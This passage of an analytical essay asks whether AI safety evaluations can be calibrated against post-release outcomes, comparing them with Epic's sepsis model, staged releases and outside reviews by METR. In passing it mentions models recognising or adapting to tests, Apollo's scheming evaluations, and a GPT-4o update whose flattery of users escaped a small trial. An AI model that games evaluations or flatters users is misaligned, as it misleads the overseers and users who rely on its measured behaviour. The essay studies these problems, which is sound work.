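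Companies' own claims can have the same flaw as the databases. X Corp. said that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that the original total was unclear. A cut of half could leave 100 violations or 1 million. The NCSC also gave no rate for its "marked rise", which supports the direction of the forecast about hacking but can't be used to calculate the forecast's factor error.

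It can also be unclear who caused a harm. xAI and X Corp. argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, while the Commissioner held the companies accountable because they had built the tool and made it available. Both could be partly right, but the people who maintain an incident database have to decide whether to record the case as a failure of the AI, a crime by its user or both. Hacking is easier to record in one respect, because attacks with the new AI tools are currently noisy and easy to detect, according to the NCSC. But the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier, in which case recorded attacks could fall while real ones rise.

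Harm also appears on a less predictable schedule than sales. Market researchers can usually count first purchases within a year. A stolen password may sit unused for months, and a person's dependence on a chatbot may take just as long to become obvious, even to that person. Anyone scoring the June warning about hacking would have counted it as a false alarm in mid-September and had to change that verdict by the end of November.

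## Whether the marketing correction can work for AI

The argument for borrowing the market researchers' method is that a developer can measure how wrong its past tests were, and the next model's test will probably be wrong in a similar way. The developer can therefore adjust the next forecast by the past error to make it more accurate. Williams and colleagues argue for keeping a record of these errors: "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses."

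Developers already use part of this reasoning for much more serious risks than rude replies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, based partly on experience with earlier models, that the company's current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive tendencies toward harm that nobody has found. It also says this argument could fail if models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, or if evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

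For the correction to work, six things have to be true:

1. Developers measure the test result and the outcome in the same way, over many launches.
2. The error is stable within a reference class.
3. The forecast states the conditions of the launch, such as features, safeguards and users.
4. The model does not adapt to the test.
5. The models with known outcomes are not a selected group.
6. Somebody keeps the record, and others can check it.

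### How many launches a correction needs

Suppose a test's forecasts are wrong by b on average, and individual errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of s. (Both are on a logarithmic scale, so that errors are ratios.) A developer with outcomes from k comparable launches can estimate b and remove it. The expected squared error of the next forecast is:

without correction: b² + s²

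with correction: s² + s²/k

The last term appears because an average over a few launches is inexact. The correction helps only if b² is larger than s²/k. The table shows the resulting errors as factors for a test whose forecasts are too low by a factor of two on average.

| Typical scatter between launches | No correction | Corrected from 3 launches | Corrected from 30 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
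| Factor of 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Factor of 3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Three launches are enough for a useful correction if the errors are similar from one launch to the next, but if they vary widely, even 30 launches don't help much.

OpenAI's record for its GPT-5 models covers only three launches. For each, the company measured 20 kinds of misbehavior the same way before and after release. One fault in the test software can distort the results for several kinds at once, so these 60 comparisons provide much less evidence than 60 separate launches would.

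Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. A replacement test has no track record, and the old test's record may not carry over. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that tests Apollo designed in May 2024 to measure skills a model would need in order to scheme, such as reasoning about itself, only weakly predicted results on the direct tests of scheming it published that December.

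### One sepsis alarm in many hospitals

Hospitals have tried to use a developer's accuracy figures for AI much simpler than a chatbot. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used version 1, which was a fixed formula, so it should be an easier case than a chatbot.

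Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

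Much of that gap seems to come from how the two sides measured sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. The AUC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Epic's figures were too low, somewhat too high or far too high, depending on which of these measures a hospital chose.

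The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

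Suppose a hospital had used this record to correct Epic's figures for version 2, released in 2022. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Version 1 had fallen short of Epic's figures by 0.13 to 0.20 in the 2021 study, so the corrected forecast would have been 0.63 to 0.73. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then measured 0.82 at Michigan and 0.85 to 0.92 at three other health systems, so the correction would have made a good forecast much worse.

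The two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently, which accounts for some of this. Epic had also replaced the formula with a different kind of model and addressed some of the faults researchers had found in version 1. A correction based on an old product is reliable only if its maker hasn't fixed those faults, and AI developers also try to fix the faults they find.

The sepsis record still offers some support for calibration. Version 2 beat version 1 at all four health systems, even though the AUCs varied. It did worst at the two systems made up only of large referral hospitals, much as version 1 had done worse with sicker patients. A narrower reference class, such as referral hospitals, might therefore give a usable correction.

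Local data worked better still. All four systems had tuned version 2 on their own past patients before using it. They also needed different alert thresholds: to catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could alert at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients than it intended.

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a hospital's own past patients is the developer's previous model in the same product, with the same kinds of users. An average over all chatbots would be much less useful.

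### Stating the launch conditions

A forecast for a model with a working filter is a poor guide to how the same model will behave without one. Suppose a developer expects 20 harmful replies per 100,000 with the filter and 200 without it. If the filter fails for a tenth of the year, the average rate will be 38. Someone who didn't know about the failure would conclude that the test was wrong by a factor of almost two, and would mistakenly apply that correction to the next model.

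This can happen without the developer knowing. According to the same blog post on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed that a classifier, part of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, had an eleven-month gap it hadn't noticed earlier. Any forecast that assumed full coverage during those months was for a product with more complete safeguards than the one in use.

Adjusting forecasts for actual launch conditions, which improved ASSESSOR's record, should in principle be easier for AI developers than for food companies. A developer can log which safeguards and features were switched on for each conversation, whereas a food company has to estimate how many people saw its advertising. The developer does need to have written down its assumptions beforehand.

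Without that, a vendor can pick whichever conditions suit it after the fact. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic as responding to the 2021 study that a higher alert threshold would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have increased the number of patients missed, and it wouldn't have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

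How an alarm reaches its users is another launch condition. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local tuning at Tufts Medicine, a hospital network near Boston. The model's AUC was 0.86 when they judged each hospital stay by its highest score, and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first, and the AUC fell to 0.53 when they simulated this.

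### Training against the test

AI developers change their models in response to test results, which is partly what the tests are for, whereas a breakfast cereal stays the same when people answer a survey about it. Kaur therefore requires evidence of a real safety property in a model that passes, "rather than of having learned to pass."

Suppose a model misbehaves 40 times per 100,000 replies in a test and 80 times in real use, so the correction factor is 2. The developer trains the next model on the failures found in the test. The test rate falls to 10, but the real rate falls only to 60, because many real failures come from prompts unlike those in the test. The correction factor is now 6. If the developer still used 2, they would forecast a real rate of 20, a third of the true figure.

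A developer can reduce this problem by withholding some test prompts from the people who train the model and basing the correction only on those prompts. The model can still recognize that it is being tested, though, and the distortion this causes can differ greatly even between consecutive models.

Outcomes can also change in response to a prediction. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and both orders are part of the definition researchers used to identify sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

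### Outcomes only for models that passed

Developers usually see public outcomes only for models that did well enough in testing to be released. The table shows eight invented models and a rule that blocks the release of any model with a test result above 60 per 100,000.

| Model | Test result | Rate in real use | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| B | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| C | 30 | 50 | Yes |
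| D | 70 | 50 | No |
| E | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| F | 90 | 70 | No |
| G | 70 | 90 | No |
| H | 110 | 90 | No |

(For the blocked models, the third column gives the rate they would have had.)

Across all eight models, the test has no bias, since test results and real rates both average 60, and the correlation between them is 0.75. Among the four released models, the test results average 35 and the real rates 45, and the correlation is only 0.45. Anyone who sees only these four will conclude that the test is too optimistic and ranks models poorly. It looks optimistic because a model is more likely to pass when its test result happens to be too low, and it ranks these four poorly because the screen has already removed the models that were easiest to tell apart. People who see only the released models also can't tell that the rule wrongly blocked D.

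Adding ten to the test result would still be a reasonable correction for the next model that passes the same screen, but it would be wrong for a model that failed. D and G both scored 70, and their real rates average 70, not 80. The correction also changes with the limit: if the developer lowered it to 40, only A and C would pass, and the average error would double to 20.

Selection may be weaker for AI than for groceries, because developers often retrain a model or add safeguards until it passes, instead of abandoning it. Developers also use some models internally without releasing them, such as one called Model 2 that Anthropic includes in its risk assessment. Records of how staff used these models could supply some of the missing data on unreleased models, although employees writing code are a poor sample of the public.

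### Who keeps the record

The developer holds the conversations, the logs and usually the test. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that companies check public datasets, collected with people's consent, against their private records. Outsiders could then make their own forecasts, but they would still depend on the company for data on the outcomes.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outside reviewer can and can't check. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but they couldn't compare that evidence with the underlying logs. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

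METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples missing from the public version also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to METR than the public evidence had. Even this limited check therefore found something the public couldn't have known, but it couldn't produce an independent rate of misbehavior.

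Access has since widened. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the arrangement covers six researchers, and that Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand.

Giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that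 the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers learn more than they did from the BASES audit, whose results are private, but they still can't repeat the calculation.

The law doesn't fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include injuries caused by loss of control over a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

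The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, and commits its signatories to monitoring their models after release. Neither requires developers to publish numerical forecasts and then the matching outcomes. A moderate increase in how much a chatbot flatters its users, compared with the previous version, would probably not count as a serious incident under either.

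Even a good public record helps only the people who act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using version 1 of Epic's model.

### Common faults in similar models

A defender of the correction can accept most of these problems and still argue that it suits common faults in successive, similar models. In these cases, there are many outcomes, the product and its users change slowly, and the developer can measure both predictions and outcomes with the same grader. Similarly, OpenAI recommends deployment simulation for problems above a certain frequency and traditional tests for rare, severe ones.

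As this reply says, the correction is most likely to work when two models are very similar. But the previous-rate baseline also works well in that case, and OpenAI's simulation did not beat it overall for GPT-5.4. A developer most needs a better forecast when a model is unlike the last one, which is also when past errors are the least reliable guide. Such models may also arrive more often. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, two models launched the same number of months apart now differ more than they used to.

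Even if a record of past errors can't improve a forecast, it can help set a safety margin. Suppose that nine in ten past forecasts were within a factor of three of the outcome, and that a developer will not release a model that misbehaves more than 50 times per 100,000. The developer should then require a forecast below about 17 per 100,000. Setting a margin requires less than a full correction does, because the errors can go in either direction as long as their usual size stays the same. A really new kind of model would need a wider margin, just as marketers discount purchase intentions more heavily for really new products.

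### Releasing in stages

The other reply is that developers can stop relying on forecasts where the correction fails. They can give a model to a few users, measure what happens, and expand access only if the results are acceptable.

The main advantage of correcting a forecast with data from a model's first users is that the developer does not have to assume the model resembles any earlier one. If the test predicted a misbehavior rate of 25 per 100,000 and the rate among the first users is 60, the developer can multiply the forecast by 2.4. Wright and Stern did much the same with early sales.

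A small first stage is enough to measure common faults, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day and gives a new model 1% of them for a week, or 7 million conversations. A fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations will appear about 700 times, so the developer can estimate its rate to within about 8%. A catastrophic fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 50% chance of appearing. Staging still limits the damage, because the expected number of these failures that week is 0.7, compared with 70 in a full release. But the developer may see none, expand the release to all users, and then have about ten of these failures a day.

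Some systems can be tested while nobody acts on their output. Tufts ran version 2 of the sepsis model silently, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians, so the researchers could compare predictions with outcomes that the scores hadn't influenced. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that testing both versions silently would have been ideal, but their hospitals depended on the alerts. A silent trial of a chatbot can measure its replies but not what people do with them.

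Staged releases of AI models have had mixed results. OpenAI's small trial of a GPT-4o update failed to detect the model's flattery because it measured whether people liked the model, and the problem emerged only in the wider rollout. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders time to fix weaknesses, but it couldn't show how often criminals would misuse the model because they weren't given access.

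Each expansion also relies on a forecast that the next users will resemble the first. A random 1% of existing users is a fair sample of that group, but not of the people a new feature attracts. A stage that lasts a few weeks will also miss harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence. And staging works only while the developer can withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.
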